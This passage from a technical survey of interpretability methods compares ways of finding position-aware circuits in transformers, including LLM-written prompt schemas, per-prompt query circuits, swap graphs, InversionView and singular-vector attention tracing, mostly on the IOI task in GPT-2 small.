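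The cancellation may not be large. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) scored edges separately at each token in five models, on prompts with a repeated prefix, and found that summing over all positions cancelled 7–13% of the total. Merging tokens within spans can't cancel more than merging all of them, so 7–13% is a rough upper limit for those prompts. Between 64% and 74% of the total was at the position where the model makes its prediction, which normally has its own span. But individual edges could lose much more than the average, and the measurement didn't include PEAP's edges between different tokens.

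Schemas also require the same spans in the same order across prompts. In some IOI prompts the indirect object comes first ("Mary and John"), and in others the subject does ("John and Mary"). Haklay and colleagues had to treat these as two datasets with separate schemas, because a single schema would need to put both names in one span. Splitting the data this way is awkward because the S-inhibition heads' position signal may encode the order of the names.

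### A language model as the labeler

Writing a schema by hand takes work and some knowledge of the task, so Haklay and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, to write it. Claude proposed a schema for each of three groups of five prompts, then combined the three schemas into one. It then tried to apply the combined schema to the sample prompts, with up to three attempts at each and an explanation of what had gone wrong. If it failed on 20% or more of them, the process started again. Otherwise, Claude applied the schema to the full dataset, one prompt at a time.

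One of the resulting IOI schemas has spans called "First Person", "Conjunction", "Second Person", "Main Event" and so on, through "Final Preposition". Another puts "Jason and Crystal" into a single span called "Primary Subjects". This division is sensible, but it merges S1, S1+1 and IO, which the IOI circuit treats separately.

A language model that sees only the text can't know which tokens matter to the model under study. In a second version, Haklay and colleagues therefore added a saliency mask. For each token, they multiplied its embedding $e_t$ by the gradient of the metric *m* with respect to that embedding, and took the length of the result as the token's saliency:

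$$s(t)=\lVert e_t\odot\nabla_{e_t}m\rVert,\qquad \text{mark } t \text{ if } \frac{e^{s(t)}}{\sum_i e^{s(i)}}>\frac1n$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens. With four tokens and saliencies of 2, 0, 0 and 1, the shares are 0.61, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.22, so the mask marks only the first token. Claude had to give a token its own span if the mask marked that token or role in many prompts. Two other ways of measuring importance led to similar schemas but needed a second set of prompts for replacement values.

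The mask measures how much a token's own embedding matters, not how much computation happens at its position. In the five sample prompts that Haklay and colleagues print, it never marks the final "to", although the name movers and S-inhibition heads act there. The final token gets its own span only because the researchers wrote a separate rule for it in their instructions.

The researchers checked the schemas in two ways. An application of a schema is valid if the spans appear in the right order and every token belongs to exactly one of them, which a program can test. To measure correctness, a person applied the same schema by hand, and the researchers counted how many spans matched. In the table, the first number in each cell is for Claude alone and the second is for Claude with the mask.

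| Task | Model under study | Valid | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| IOI, "Mary" first | GPT-2 small | 92.4% / 98.7% | 88.3% / 86.8% |
| IOI, "Mary" first | Llama-3-8B | 99.9% / 96.1% | 96.0% / 96.3% |
| Winobias | Llama-3-8B | 98.5% / 96.5% | 89.0% / 98.6% |

These figures come from the most valid of three runs in each setting. In 14 of the 42 runs, counting the word-order datasets separately, fewer than 90% of the applications were valid, and in the worst run only 48% were. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B didn't meet the researchers' threshold at all. Language models have improved a lot since then, so this problem may well be smaller now. But neither check would catch a schema like "Primary Subjects", which a model can apply perfectly even though it hides the circuit.

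### How good the circuits were

The better test is whether a schema leads to a small, faithful circuit. In every task, the position-aware circuits scored high on hard faithfulness (agreement with the model's predicted token) with far fewer edges than position-blind ones. This was true whether the schema was made by hand, written by Claude alone, or written with the mask.

On Greater-Than, the masked schema did about as well as the hand-made one. Both split the starting year into its first two and last two digits, which makes sense because the task depends on the last two. The schema from Claude alone put all four digits in one span. Its small circuits were less faithful than those from the other two schemas, but its larger ones were more faithful.

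On IOI in GPT-2 small, the automatic schemas did almost as well as the hand-made one. In Llama-3-8B, they did slightly better in the main run. Haklay and colleagues suggest that a schema based on how GPT-2 solves the task may not suit a different model.

Winobias is a harder test because its sentences vary more. In one prompt, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and the model must complete a second sentence saying who "she" is. The right answer is "doctor", but Llama-3-8B answered "nurse" or its equivalent on 65% of such prompts. The researchers kept only the prompts it got wrong, to find the components behind the bias. The mask again helped, and with it Claude's schema did about as well as the hand-made one. Oddly, some fairly small circuits were unfaithful to the model because they gave the right answer at a significant rate, and the bias returned as the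 circuits grew.

The benefit of the mask is less certain than the benefit of separating positions. Across all three runs, the three kinds of schema did not differ significantly for IOI in Llama-3-8B, and the differences in GPT-2 small were sometimes small too. On Winobias, the hand-made schema generally matched the model's predictions best. Every schema-based method still beat the position-blind circuits on IOI in Llama-3-8B, so using a reasonable division of the prompt seems to matter more than how it was made.

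### Automatic, but not label-free

Haklay and colleagues call their approach "fully automated discovery of position-sensitive circuits". This is fair for the schema step, since no person has to write or apply the spans. But people still chose the datasets, the replacement values and the metric, and separated the IOI prompts by word order.

The method still involves semantic labels, since Claude is instructed to use "syntactic and semantic rules" and to give each span a title. The titles don't affect the calculation, so replacing "First Person" with "span 2" would give exactly the same circuit. The search depends on matching tokens across prompts, which Claude does using its understanding of what the words mean and do. Claude may even have read about the IOI circuit during training.

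This matters most for behaviours that nobody has studied. A schema for IOI is easy to judge because the manual circuit shows which positions should be separate. For an unfamiliar task, Claude might divide the prompt by grammar while the model uses another structure, and an edge between two of Claude's spans could mix several unrelated mechanisms. The mask reduces this risk by including some information from the model. Haklay and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard for schemas and that they don't know which kinds generally work best. For prompts without a common structure, such as random passages from the web, there may be no useful schema at all.

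### One circuit per prompt

Explaining a single answer doesn't require averaging over prompts. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) searches for a separate circuit for each prompt. It scores edges with EAP-IG, a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients, and keeps the highest-scoring edges up to a set limit.

Most of their tests use multiple-choice exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU. The counterfactual keeps the answer options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?". The usual faithfulness score is unstable here because it divides by the gap between the model's scores on the two prompts, which can be tiny for a single question. On one marketing question, the model scored −0.04 on the original and −0.16 on the counterfactual, while the circuit scored 0.10. The usual formula gives 0.26/0.12, or about 2.2. Wu and Barez instead measure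 how far the circuit misses the model in either direction:

$$\mathrm{NDF}=1-\min\left(\left|\frac{m(N)-m(C)}{m(N)-m'(N)}\right|,\,1\right)$$

Here $m(N)$ and $m(C)$ are the scores of the model and the circuit on the original prompt, and $m'(N)$ is the model's score on the counterfactual. In the example, the circuit's score differs from the model's by 0.14, more than the gap of 0.12 between the model's two scores, so its NDF (normalized deviation faithfulness) is 0. An NDF of 0.6 means the circuit's score differs from the model's by 40% of the gap.

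Without averaging, the scores are much noisier. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 1,000 edges found from one prompt recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on that prompt, while a circuit of the same size found from the whole dataset recovered about 65% of its performance overall. Wu and Barez attribute this to noise in the gradients and to interactions between edges, which are missed when each edge is scored separately. An edge may score high on one prompt by chance, and averaging over many prompts reduces the effect. The problem was worse on MMLU, where a circuit in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct needed about 200,000 of the model's 386,713 edges to reach an NDF of 0.6.

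Their remedy, Best-of-N, is to try several circuits. GPT-4o rewrites the question nine times, and the method builds one circuit from the original and one from each paraphrase. It then runs all ten on the original question and keeps the one with the highest NDF. The circuits chosen this way reached an average NDF of 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model. Averaging the ten sets of edge scores worked no better than using the original question alone.

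Picking the best of ten circuits on the question being explained favours lucky circuits to some extent. Luck can't explain most of the result, though, because the best of ten *random* circuits stayed near 0.2 on astronomy questions until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. Wu and Barez also compared seven 500-edge circuits for one IOI sentence: one averaged over 1,000 sentences, one from the sentence itself, and five from other IOI sentences used as its paraphrases. All seven shared 66 edges, whereas seven random circuits of that size would almost certainly share none.

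However, query circuits don't separate token positions. Each head is a single node, regardless of the prompt's length. Best-of-N depends on this because a paraphrase has different words and often a different length. Separating the positions would bring back the matching problem, since an edge at the paraphrase's twelfth token has no obvious counterpart in the original question.

One variant in the paper might avoid this by adding random noise to the original prompt's edge scores instead of rewriting the prompt, so the positions never change. It showed potential for finding small, faithful circuits on astronomy questions, though paraphrases worked better. Wu and Barez used it only with whole heads.

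A circuit for one prompt doesn't show which of its parts are general. Between 30% and 50% of the edges in the single-prompt IOI circuits also appeared in the averaged circuit. The others may be specific to one sentence or may be noise. Finding out which requires comparing circuits from several prompts, and if the circuits include positions, someone has to decide which positions correspond across prompts.

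### Information flow routes

An earlier single-prompt method does keep positions apart. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, start from the residual stream at the last token and trace backwards, keeping the contributions that make up a large enough share of each vector. If a vector *y* is a sum of parts $z_1,\dots,z_k$, the importance of one part is

$$\frac{p(z_j)}{\sum_i p(z_i)},\qquad p(z)=\max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert z-y\rVert_1,\,0\big)$$

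where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. For example, if *y* = (4, 2) is the sum of (3, 1) and (1, 1), the parts get *p* values of 4 and 2, so their importances are 0.67 and 0.33. Each head contributes a separate part for every token it attends to, which makes the result a graph of token positions. The method needs only one forward pass and no counterfactual or chosen answer. For a batch of 50 IOI prompts it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC.

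The method's simplicity limits what it can show. It measures a part's importance by its share of the residual stream, whether or not that part affects the answer. It also treats attention weights as fixed, so it traces what a head copied but not why the head attended there. A part that points against the sum gets an importance of zero, so the method could miss heads that mainly remove information.

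On IOI, the routes consisted largely of heads from the manual circuit, but they also included several heads that were active on nearly every prompt. These generic heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for prompts with three different names, but this step reintroduces counterfactuals. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used the method to study multilingual models, also reports that the method tends to find more generic components and larger circuits than path patching.

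Ferrando and Voita summarized many prompts by counting how often each head appeared anywhere in the routes. This count works for prompts of any length and needs no labels, but it loses the distinction their method had made between positions.

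## Grouping prompts by what a head treats as the same

Scoring a model's connections shows where information travels, but not what the information is. Wang and colleagues had to guess that the S-inhibition heads carry a position as well as a name, then confirm it with specially written sentences. Variengien (2023), in *Input Swap Graphs*, tries to avoid the guess. If a head passes on the same information for two prompts, replacing its input from one prompt with its input from the other should leave the model's prediction unchanged. A program can test every pair of prompts this way and group those that the head treats as the same. A person can then look for what the prompts in each group have in common.

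### Building a swap graph

A swap graph describes one component, such as head 9.9 at the last token, and has one node for each prompt. For every ordered pair of prompts *x* and *x′*, the program runs the model on *x* but gives the component the input it would have had on *x′*. This is activation patching with every prompt serving in turn as the counterfactual for every other. The program then measures how far the prediction has moved:

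$$d(x,x')=D_{KL}\big(P(x),\,P[C(x'),x]\big)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the model's normal distribution over next tokens, and $P[C(x'),x]$ is the distribution after the swap in component *C*.

Algorithms that look for groups in a network need similarities rather than distances, so a Gaussian kernel converts one into the other:

$$w(x,x')=\exp\left(-\frac{d(x,x')^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Variengien sets $\sigma$ to the 25th percentile of all distances. A swap at that distance gets a weight of 0.61, and one at three times the distance gets 0.01. The Louvain method, a standard algorithm, then divides the prompts into communities, which are groups with stronger internal connections than expected by chance.

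With 100 prompts there are 10,000 pairs, so one head at one token takes about 10,000 forward passes, or under two minutes at ten milliseconds per pass. All 144 heads of GPT-2 small take four hours at one token, and all the head-position pairs of a sixteen-token prompt take more than two and a half days. The time grows with the square of the number of prompts, so 1,000 prompts would take a hundred times as long.

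Variengien suggests estimating the swaps' effects with attribution patching, but a first-order estimate would fail here. The KL divergence from the normal prediction is zero before the patch, which is its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and the estimate would be zero for every swap. A faster version would need another metric or a second-order estimate.

### A program with a hidden digit

Variengien illustrates the idea with a processor that takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, and returns one. An investigator can exchange parts between two running copies but can't read the program. For the input (12, 30), the processor returns 12. If one component gets its input from a run on (23, 11) instead, the processor returns 13. This shows that the component affects the output, but it doesn't show what the component stores.

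It stores *b* modulo 10, the last digit of *b*. The two outputs fit a program that adds this digit to *a*. The table shows what such a program would return for every swap among four inputs. Each row is the input to the rest of the program, and each column is the input to the component.

| | (12, 30) | (23, 11) | (7, 41) | (5, 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 30) | 12 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| (23, 11) | 23 | 24 | 24 | 23 |
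| (7, 41) | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| (5, 60) | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Swapping between (12, 30) and (5, 60) changes neither output, and the same is true of (23, 11) and (7, 41). So the prompts form two groups, one where *b* ends in 0 and one where it ends in 1.

However, *b* is also even in one group and odd in the other, so we can't tell from these four inputs whether the component stores the last digit or only whether *b* is odd. Adding (9, 32) would distinguish these possibilities, because 32 is even but its last digit would change the output of every other input, so it would form its own group. Variengien's example uses seven inputs, whose groups are enough to suggest *b* modulo 10. In a language model, too, a swap graph can only distinguish two variables if they vary separately in the prompts.

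### What the IOI heads group together

For GPT-2 small, Variengien used IOI prompts with only five possible names. The outputs of name mover 9.9 formed clear clusters by indirect object, so prompts with the answer "Mary" were grouped together. The exceptions were a few prompts with different indirect objects that sat close together in the middle of the plot, and all of them mentioned a bone. GPT-2 may handle these sentences differently, although other sentences about bones didn't show this pattern.

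Swapping only the head's query gave two clusters instead, which matched the order of the names. "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob…" was in one cluster and "Bob and Alice went to the store. Bob…" was in the other. This is the position signal, and it appeared without anyone writing sentences to isolate it.

The original test did not settle whether the signal encodes the order of the names or the distance between the two mentions of the subject. The two mentions are eight tokens apart in both "When John and Mary went to the store, John" and "Then, Matthew and Michael had a long argument, and afterwards Michael", but the first prompt repeats the first name and the second repeats the second name. A head that read only the distance would treat these prompts alike. If Variengien's prompts mixed such templates, as the original IOI data does, the two clean clusters are evidence that the signal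 encodes order.

The S-inhibition heads' outputs also formed two clusters by name order, which contained partial clusters by subject. When Variengien kept only prompts with one name order, head 8.6's outputs divided mainly by subject. This agrees with the earlier finding that the position signal outweighs the token signal. The method didn't work for induction head 5.9, whose graph had no structure that Variengien was willing to interpret.

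The strongest argument for the method is that it revealed heads that track gender, which nobody was looking for. Variengien repeated the study on battlestar, which has the same architecture as GPT-2 small. Head 8.3, which seemed to act as an S-inhibition head, gave two clear clusters. Reading the sentences showed that the clusters matched the gender of the subject's name rather than the order of the names, and this still held with 88 names instead of five. Head 9.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the weaker backup name movers, also tracked gender. The task doesn't require gender, so researchers would have had little reason to write counterfactuals for it.

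### When the groups mislead

If a component stores the same value for two prompts, swapping its value between them can't change the output. But the output can also stay the same when the values differ, as Variengien shows with three small programs.

One program returns *a* × *b*, and the component stores *b*. For the input (0, 3), the output is zero whatever *b* is, so replacing the stored 3 with the 5 from (2, 5) has no effect. But putting the 3 into (2, 5) changes the output from 10 to 6, so the two inputs are connected in only one direction. An investigator could remove inputs like (0, 3), where changing the component never affects the output.

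This doesn't help with a program that returns *a* modulo *b*, where the component stores *a*. For the input (46, 2), replacing 46 with 22 leaves the remainder at 0. For (22, 10), replacing 22 with 46 changes the remainder from 2 to 6. The connection again runs only one way, even though the component matters for both inputs.

Inputs can be interchangeable in both directions even when a component stores different values for them, so there is no one-way connection to warn of the difference. For example, suppose a program returns only whether *a* + *b* is odd, and the component stores the sum. Inputs with sums of 3, 5 and 11 can then replace one another without changing the output, so they form a perfect group even though the component stores three different values.

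The groups are therefore more reliable if the output always depends on the component and contains enough information that different values rarely give the same result. It also helps if the stored variable has few possible values, which is why Variengien used five names. Suppose 2% of swaps between prompts with different names happen to change the output very little. With five equally common names, 20% of all pairs share a name, and accidental connections add only 1.6%. With 100 names, 1% of pairs share a name and accidental connections add about 2%, so most connections in the graph would be accidental.

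The need for a rich output is also a reason to use the KL divergence rather than the logit difference. When head 9.9 gets its input from a prompt about Anna, it raises the logit of "Anna". This affects the KL divergence but not the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John". Head 9.9's clusters were less clear with the logit difference, and they vanished when Variengien narrowed the kernel to the 5th percentile, while the same change sharpened the KL clusters. He doesn't fully understand why the two metrics give such different results. The S-inhibition heads still showed similar patterns with the logit difference.

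The KL divergence also needs no chosen answer, but it groups prompts by anything that affects the next token. For example, "gave a drink to" could continue with "her" or "him", and a head that tracks the subject's gender might change the probabilities of those words without affecting the choice between "Mary" and "John". This could explain the gender heads, although Variengien does not determine what they do.

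### Larger models

Looking at plots isn't practical for thousands of components. For GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, Variengien had a program compare each component's communities with eight variables, such as the indirect object or the order of the names. The comparison uses the adjusted Rand index:

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{R-E[R]}{1-E[R]}$$

*R* is the share of prompt pairs on which two groupings agree, meaning that both put the prompts together or both separate them. $E[R]$ is the share expected by chance. An index of 1 means the groupings are identical, and unrelated groupings average 0.

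In all four models, including GPT-2 small, some heads at the last token grouped prompts by the indirect object, as name movers do. Others grouped them by the order of the names, the subject or the subject's gender. Variengien suspects that these correspond to the S-inhibition heads. The groupings of many components in Pythia and GPT-Neo matched none of the eight variables well. The MLPs' groupings often resembled each other, with an index above 0.5, but their index with the closest variable, the object in the sentence, was only 0.1 to 0.25. Some MLPs seemed to respond to the sentence's ending, such as "said to" or "give it to".

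A grouping can have a low index even when it reflects what the head tracks. Suppose a head tracks both the order of the names and which of five people is the subject, and divides 100 prompts perfectly into the ten combinations. The grouping's index would be only 0.19 with order and 0.59 with subject. Scoring one variable at a time therefore underrates heads that track several, and such heads may be more common in larger models.

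Variengien also tested whether the groups have any causal meaning. If the prompts in a group are interchangeable, exchanging them at random should do little damage, even in many components at once. He exchanged prompts in every component up to a given layer, both within these groups and within groups of prompts that had similar activation vectors. Exchanges within large groups from swap graphs did less damage than exchanges within equally large groups from activations. For small groups, the two methods did about equally well, and clustering activations needs only one forward pass per prompt.

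A harder test is to use the groups to change the model's answer. Variengien selected important components whose groups matched the order of the names, the subject or the subject's gender. He then patched in inputs from prompts where these properties fitted the indirect object instead. In GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell from 3.8 to −2.9, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". In three of the four models, all except Pythia, patching less than 3% of the heads was enough to make the model prefer the wrong name.

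Giving the same components random inputs always had a smaller effect, so damage alone can't explain the reversal. The attention weights also changed as expected. In GPT-2 XL, the heads that copy names attended less to the indirect object (from 0.46 to 0.21) and more to the subject (from 0.05 to 0.23).

Making the larger models produce a third name was less successful. Variengien patched the heads that seemed to copy the indirect object to make them copy a different name. This made the new name more likely, but its probability stayed far below the original answer's usual probability, even with over 10% of the heads patched. Larger models may have other ways of producing the answer that these swaps don't affect.

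### Labels in the prompts and positions

Scoring the swaps and forming the groups in a swap graph requires no labels. Neither does comparing two components' groupings, so a program could sort heads by similar function without naming the function. But labels still enter through the choice of prompts and the interpretation of the groups. The prompts came from IOI templates, and Variengien limited the names because he expected names to matter. He mostly interpreted the groups by checking them against variables he had already thought of. For the gender heads, he found the variable by reading the sentences, which shows that this check is optional.

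A researcher also has to choose the token position. The accompanying code, *swap graphs*, builds a graph for every component at one position, often the last, which is easy to match across prompts because every prompt has a last token. To study an induction head, a researcher has to swap its output at the second "John" in one prompt with its output at the second "Michael" in another, and must specify that these two positions correspond.

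In principle, the swaps themselves could be used to match the positions. Each node would be one token in one prompt, and the groups would show which tokens a head treats alike. But 100 prompts of sixteen tokens have 1,600 nodes, which form 2.56 million pairs. Testing every pair on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small would take about 43 days at ten milliseconds per pass. Prescreening the heads by their effect on the logits would reduce this time.

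No published method appears to both list the positions that each head reads and screen them by their effect on the logits without using semantic labels. The method of Haklay and colleagues comes closest on listing and screening, but it relies on labeled spans to combine results across prompts. Swap graphs reduce the need to name what a head carries, but researchers still have to choose where to look.

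### Grouping by similar activations

Instead of comparing effects, one can compare a head's activations directly. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, define the information in an activation *z* by the set of inputs that produce nearly the same activation:

$$B=\{x : D(f(x),z)\le\epsilon\}$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation for input *x*, *D* is a measure of distance and $\epsilon$ is a threshold. If every input in the set has "Justin" as its indirect object but differs in other ways, the activation probably encodes that name and little else.

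There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so Huang and colleagues train a second model to write inputs that could have produced a given activation. They run these inputs through the original model and keep the ones whose activations are close to the given one.

For IOI, they could read both the token signal and the position signal from the generated sentences without writing any counterfactuals. Their interpretations agreed with Wang and colleagues' for all 26 heads except 0.1, 0.10 and 5.9. Head 5.9 also gave the uninterpretable swap graph.

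InversionView can match positions without labels by measuring the distance at every token of a generated input and keeping the closest one. The researchers didn't always do this, and for head 9.9 they show results with the position fixed at the final "to". They also trained the second model on IOI sentences, so the template still limited what it could find.

Activation distance can miss differences that matter later in the model. Huang and colleagues trained a small transformer to count how often a letter occurs in a string, which it did with 99.5% accuracy. For one input with a count of three, the activations of some inputs with a count of four were closer than that of another input with a count of three. The next MLP then moved the activations for different counts further apart. Grouping by distance before the MLP would have put inputs with different counts together, whereas a swap graph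 should separate them if swapping their activations changes the final count.

A person also has to choose the threshold and read the generated inputs, which Huang and colleagues say can be laborious. They had some success using Claude 3, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, for this job. Claude 3 identified the main information in almost all cases on a small network that adds three-digit numbers.

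### Grouping around a hypothesis

Later work has mostly used interchangeable prompts to test existing explanations. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats activation patching as a way to check whether a network implements a simpler causal model, and calls such a patch an interchange intervention. The simpler model predicts the effect of each patch, and researchers count how often the network's behavior matches the prediction.

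Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, build a graph from these results. They connect two prompts if swaps in both directions have the effect that the hypothesis predicts, which may be a change in the output. Swap graphs involve no such prediction and are based only on swaps that change nothing. Li, Tan and colleagues then search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. The hypothesis works inside such a group, and the prompts left out show where it fails.

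They applied this to a form of position information in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The prompts listed ten events, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then asked about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the event's place in the list, but only 24% of the prompt pairs agreed with it. The largest group was mainly questions about the first three events and the last one. The hypothesis mostly failed for the fourth to ninth events. Researchers had already found this pattern by checking each place separately, but here it came directly from the graph.

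In a simpler case, the method could fill in most of the hypothesis itself. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C" from three true-or-false conditions. They started with a hypothesis that contained only the final answer, and examined an activation where 78% of swaps agreed with that hypothesis. The prompts split into two groups according to whether "A and B" was true. This split makes sense if the activation encodes only C, because C alone determines the answer whenever "A and B" is false. Such an activation would agree on 81% of swaps if the three conditions were independent and each true half the time, which is close to the measured 78%. Repeating the analysis on "A and B" separated A from B.

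This is closer to discovering variables than to testing them, but people still specified the task and interpreted the groups. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a prior understanding of the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also fixes its prompt categories in advance, then swaps activations between all 25 pairings of them.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) tries to learn the high-level variables from the effects of interventions instead of starting from a proposed hypothesis. It assumes that many low-level parts do similar jobs, so a few variables can summarize them. So far, its tests cover simulated systems with known answers and a network that does arithmetic.

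## Reading a head's inputs from its weights and from learned features

A swap graph takes thousands of forward passes for one head at one token, and it shows which prompts the head treats alike but not what the head reads. For queries and keys, we can study what the head reads more directly and with less compute. An attention score is a product of two residual stream vectors and the head's weights, so if we split each vector into parts, the score is exactly a sum with one term for each pair of parts. Choosing the parts is the hard step. Researchers have used directions taken from the head's weights, features learned by autoencoders, and pieces of the weight matrices.

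### Splitting an attention score

The score that a head at position *t* gives to position *s* is

$$a_{t,s}=\frac{q_t\cdot k_s}{\sqrt d}=\frac{x_t^\top\,\Omega\,x_s}{\sqrt d},\qquad \Omega=W_Q^\top W_K$$

This is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other stays fixed. So if $x_t=\sum_i y_i$ and $x_s=\sum_j z_j$, then

$$a_{t,s}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_i\sum_j y_i^\top\,\Omega\,z_j$$

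As before, the formula leaves out normalisation.

Suppose the stream at the final "to" of an IOI sentence has two parts, one meaning that a name should come next and one, from an S-inhibition head, meaning that the name shouldn't be "John". The stream at "John" also has two parts, one that all names share and one specific to "John". With invented numbers, the score splits like this:

| Part at "to" | "a name" | "John" |
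|---|---|---|
| "a name comes next" | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| "avoid John" | −0.5 | −2.0 |

The total is 1. At "Mary" the only difference is that the part specific to "Mary" scores 0 with "avoid John", so the total is 3. The softmax therefore gives "Mary" $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as much attention as "John".

The largest number in the table doesn't explain this preference, because it is 3.0 at both names, and raising all the scores equally leaves the softmax unchanged. Sorting the pairs by size would still put that pair first. The strongest pair of autoencoder features for name mover 9.9 had the same weakness.

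### Singular vectors

A singular value decomposition writes the matrix $\Omega$ as a sum of simple pieces, each with one direction for the query side and one for the key side:

$$\Omega=\sum_k\sigma_k\,u_kv_k^\top,\qquad a_{t,s}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\sum_k (x_t\cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x_s)$$

A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pieces, because its queries and keys have 64 entries. The pieces have no cross terms, so the score is a sum of only 64 numbers. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, had already used singular vectors to find channels through which heads in different layers communicate. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) used singular vectors to estimate how much one head changes another's score, dividing the credit equally between the two tokens.

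Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, gave the problem a causal definition. For a head that attends from one token to another, they look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest set of directions such that, if those components hadn't written along those directions, the attention would not have happened. Singular vectors provide the candidate directions. The softmax is harder to deal with because it isn't linear, so they replace it with "relative attention", the score at *s* minus the average score at the other positions:

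$$c_{t,s}=a_{t,s}-\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{r\le t,\;r\neq s}a_{t,r}$$

Suppose a head at the fourth token scores "Mary" at 3, "John" at 1 and two other words at 0.5 and 0. The other three scores average 0.5, so the relative attention on "Mary" is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Relative attention is always positive when a token receives more than an equal share of the attention (here, a quarter).

Relative attention is linear, so it also splits into one term per singular vector. If the terms are 2.0, 1.4, 0.5, −0.6 and −0.8, the first two add up to more than the total of 2.5, so the search can keep only those two directions. It then calculates how much each earlier head, MLP and embedding contributed along them, and keeps the smallest set of components that accounts for the total. The search explains the heads in that set next. A single forward pass produces all the vectors it needs, so it doesn't require patching,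 counterfactual prompts or training an autoencoder.

Franco and Crovella report that the subspaces are consistently small and that intervening on the signals changes the model's performance while barely changing the residual stream. They also found "control signals" behind attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first) that heads attend to heavily by default. On IOI, the signals came from the attended token in GPT-2 and from the attending token in Gemma-2 2B.

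Relative attention, the linear substitute, counts all the competing tokens equally, while the softmax gives little weight to those with low scores. In the example, lowering the last word's score from 0 to −9 would raise the relative attention on "Mary" from 2.5 to 5.5, but its actual share of attention only from 0.79 to 0.82. A trace can therefore include components that only lower the score of a word that was already getting little attention.

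### Tracing with the real softmax

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACC++, a successor that removes the substitute. Each candidate signal is now what one component writes along one singular direction. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has 118 earlier components, counting the embedding as one, so there are about 7,500 candidates on the query side. ACC++ ranks them by their effect on the true attention weight, using gradients averaged along a path. It then removes them from the top down, recomputing the attention each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. On the key side, it removes each candidate at every position the head can attend to, because all of these positions compete in the softmax.

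Removing signals cumulatively also helps with redundancy. If either of two signals is enough to keep the attention on "Mary", ACC++ should list both, because it keeps removing signals until the attention drops.

The traces became much smaller. The table gives the average size of an IOI circuit for a single prompt.

| Model | Nodes, original method | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, original method | Edges, ACC++ |
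|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Even so, 85 nodes is over three times the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, although the 85 can include MLPs and embeddings as well as heads.

As a causal test, Franco and colleagues removed subsets of the signals on IOI. This changed the residual stream by roughly 14% of its length, leaving it almost as long as the original and with a cosine similarity to it of about 0.99. The change often had a measurable effect on the model's performance. This test is more demanding than ablating a whole head, because most of what the head wrote stays in place.

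ACC++ starts its trace with the components that directly affect a chosen direction, such as the logit of the right answer, and then selects all further components by their effect on attention. An early head can therefore enter the circuit because a later head's attention depends on it, without any check that the early head matters to the answer. Somebody also has to choose the starting direction, although a program could use the model's top prediction.

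The decomposition into singular vectors has no reconstruction error, but ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, and its threshold is a heuristic. It also follows only the inputs to queries and keys. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads receive information about the repeated name mainly through their values, so ACC++ would find the duplicate token heads only if those heads also affect where the S-inhibition heads attend.

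The output is nonetheless close to a label-free result. It consists of a head, the two tokens, the query or key route, and a direction in the residual stream, and producing it doesn't require describing any word. It may also make it easier to match positions across prompts. A head's singular vectors are the same for every prompt, even in rotary models, where ACC++ rotates the residual stream vectors instead of using a different matrix for each distance. A program can therefore check whether a head received the same signal in two prompts without deciding which tokens correspond.

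Franco and colleagues compared IOI circuits by the connections and singular directions they shared. GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clean clusters according to which name came first, and the fifteen sentence templates made no clear difference within each cluster. Pythia-160M's circuits clustered by wording. The GPT-2 result adds to the evidence from swap graphs that the position signal encodes the names' order.

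The signals are named only afterwards. A language model proposes a short description of each signal based on the contexts in ordinary text where the signal is strongest. A second step then tests whether a judge model accepts the description more often for those contexts than for random ones. By this criterion, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The criterion is fairly lenient, since a vague description can pass if it does better than chance.

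The descriptions do suggest a mechanism for name mover 9.9. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads contribute a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair" to "Kelly". Head 8.6 writes the matching feature at "to", which steers 9.9 to "Kelly" and away from "Jack". This mechanism can't work when the indirect object comes first, and the model then seems to rely on vaguer cues about parallel structure. The head therefore reads different information in the two kinds of sentence, which a list of heads would not show. Similarly, mGPT, a multilingual model, used many of the same components but partly different signals for IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese.

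### Features from autoencoders

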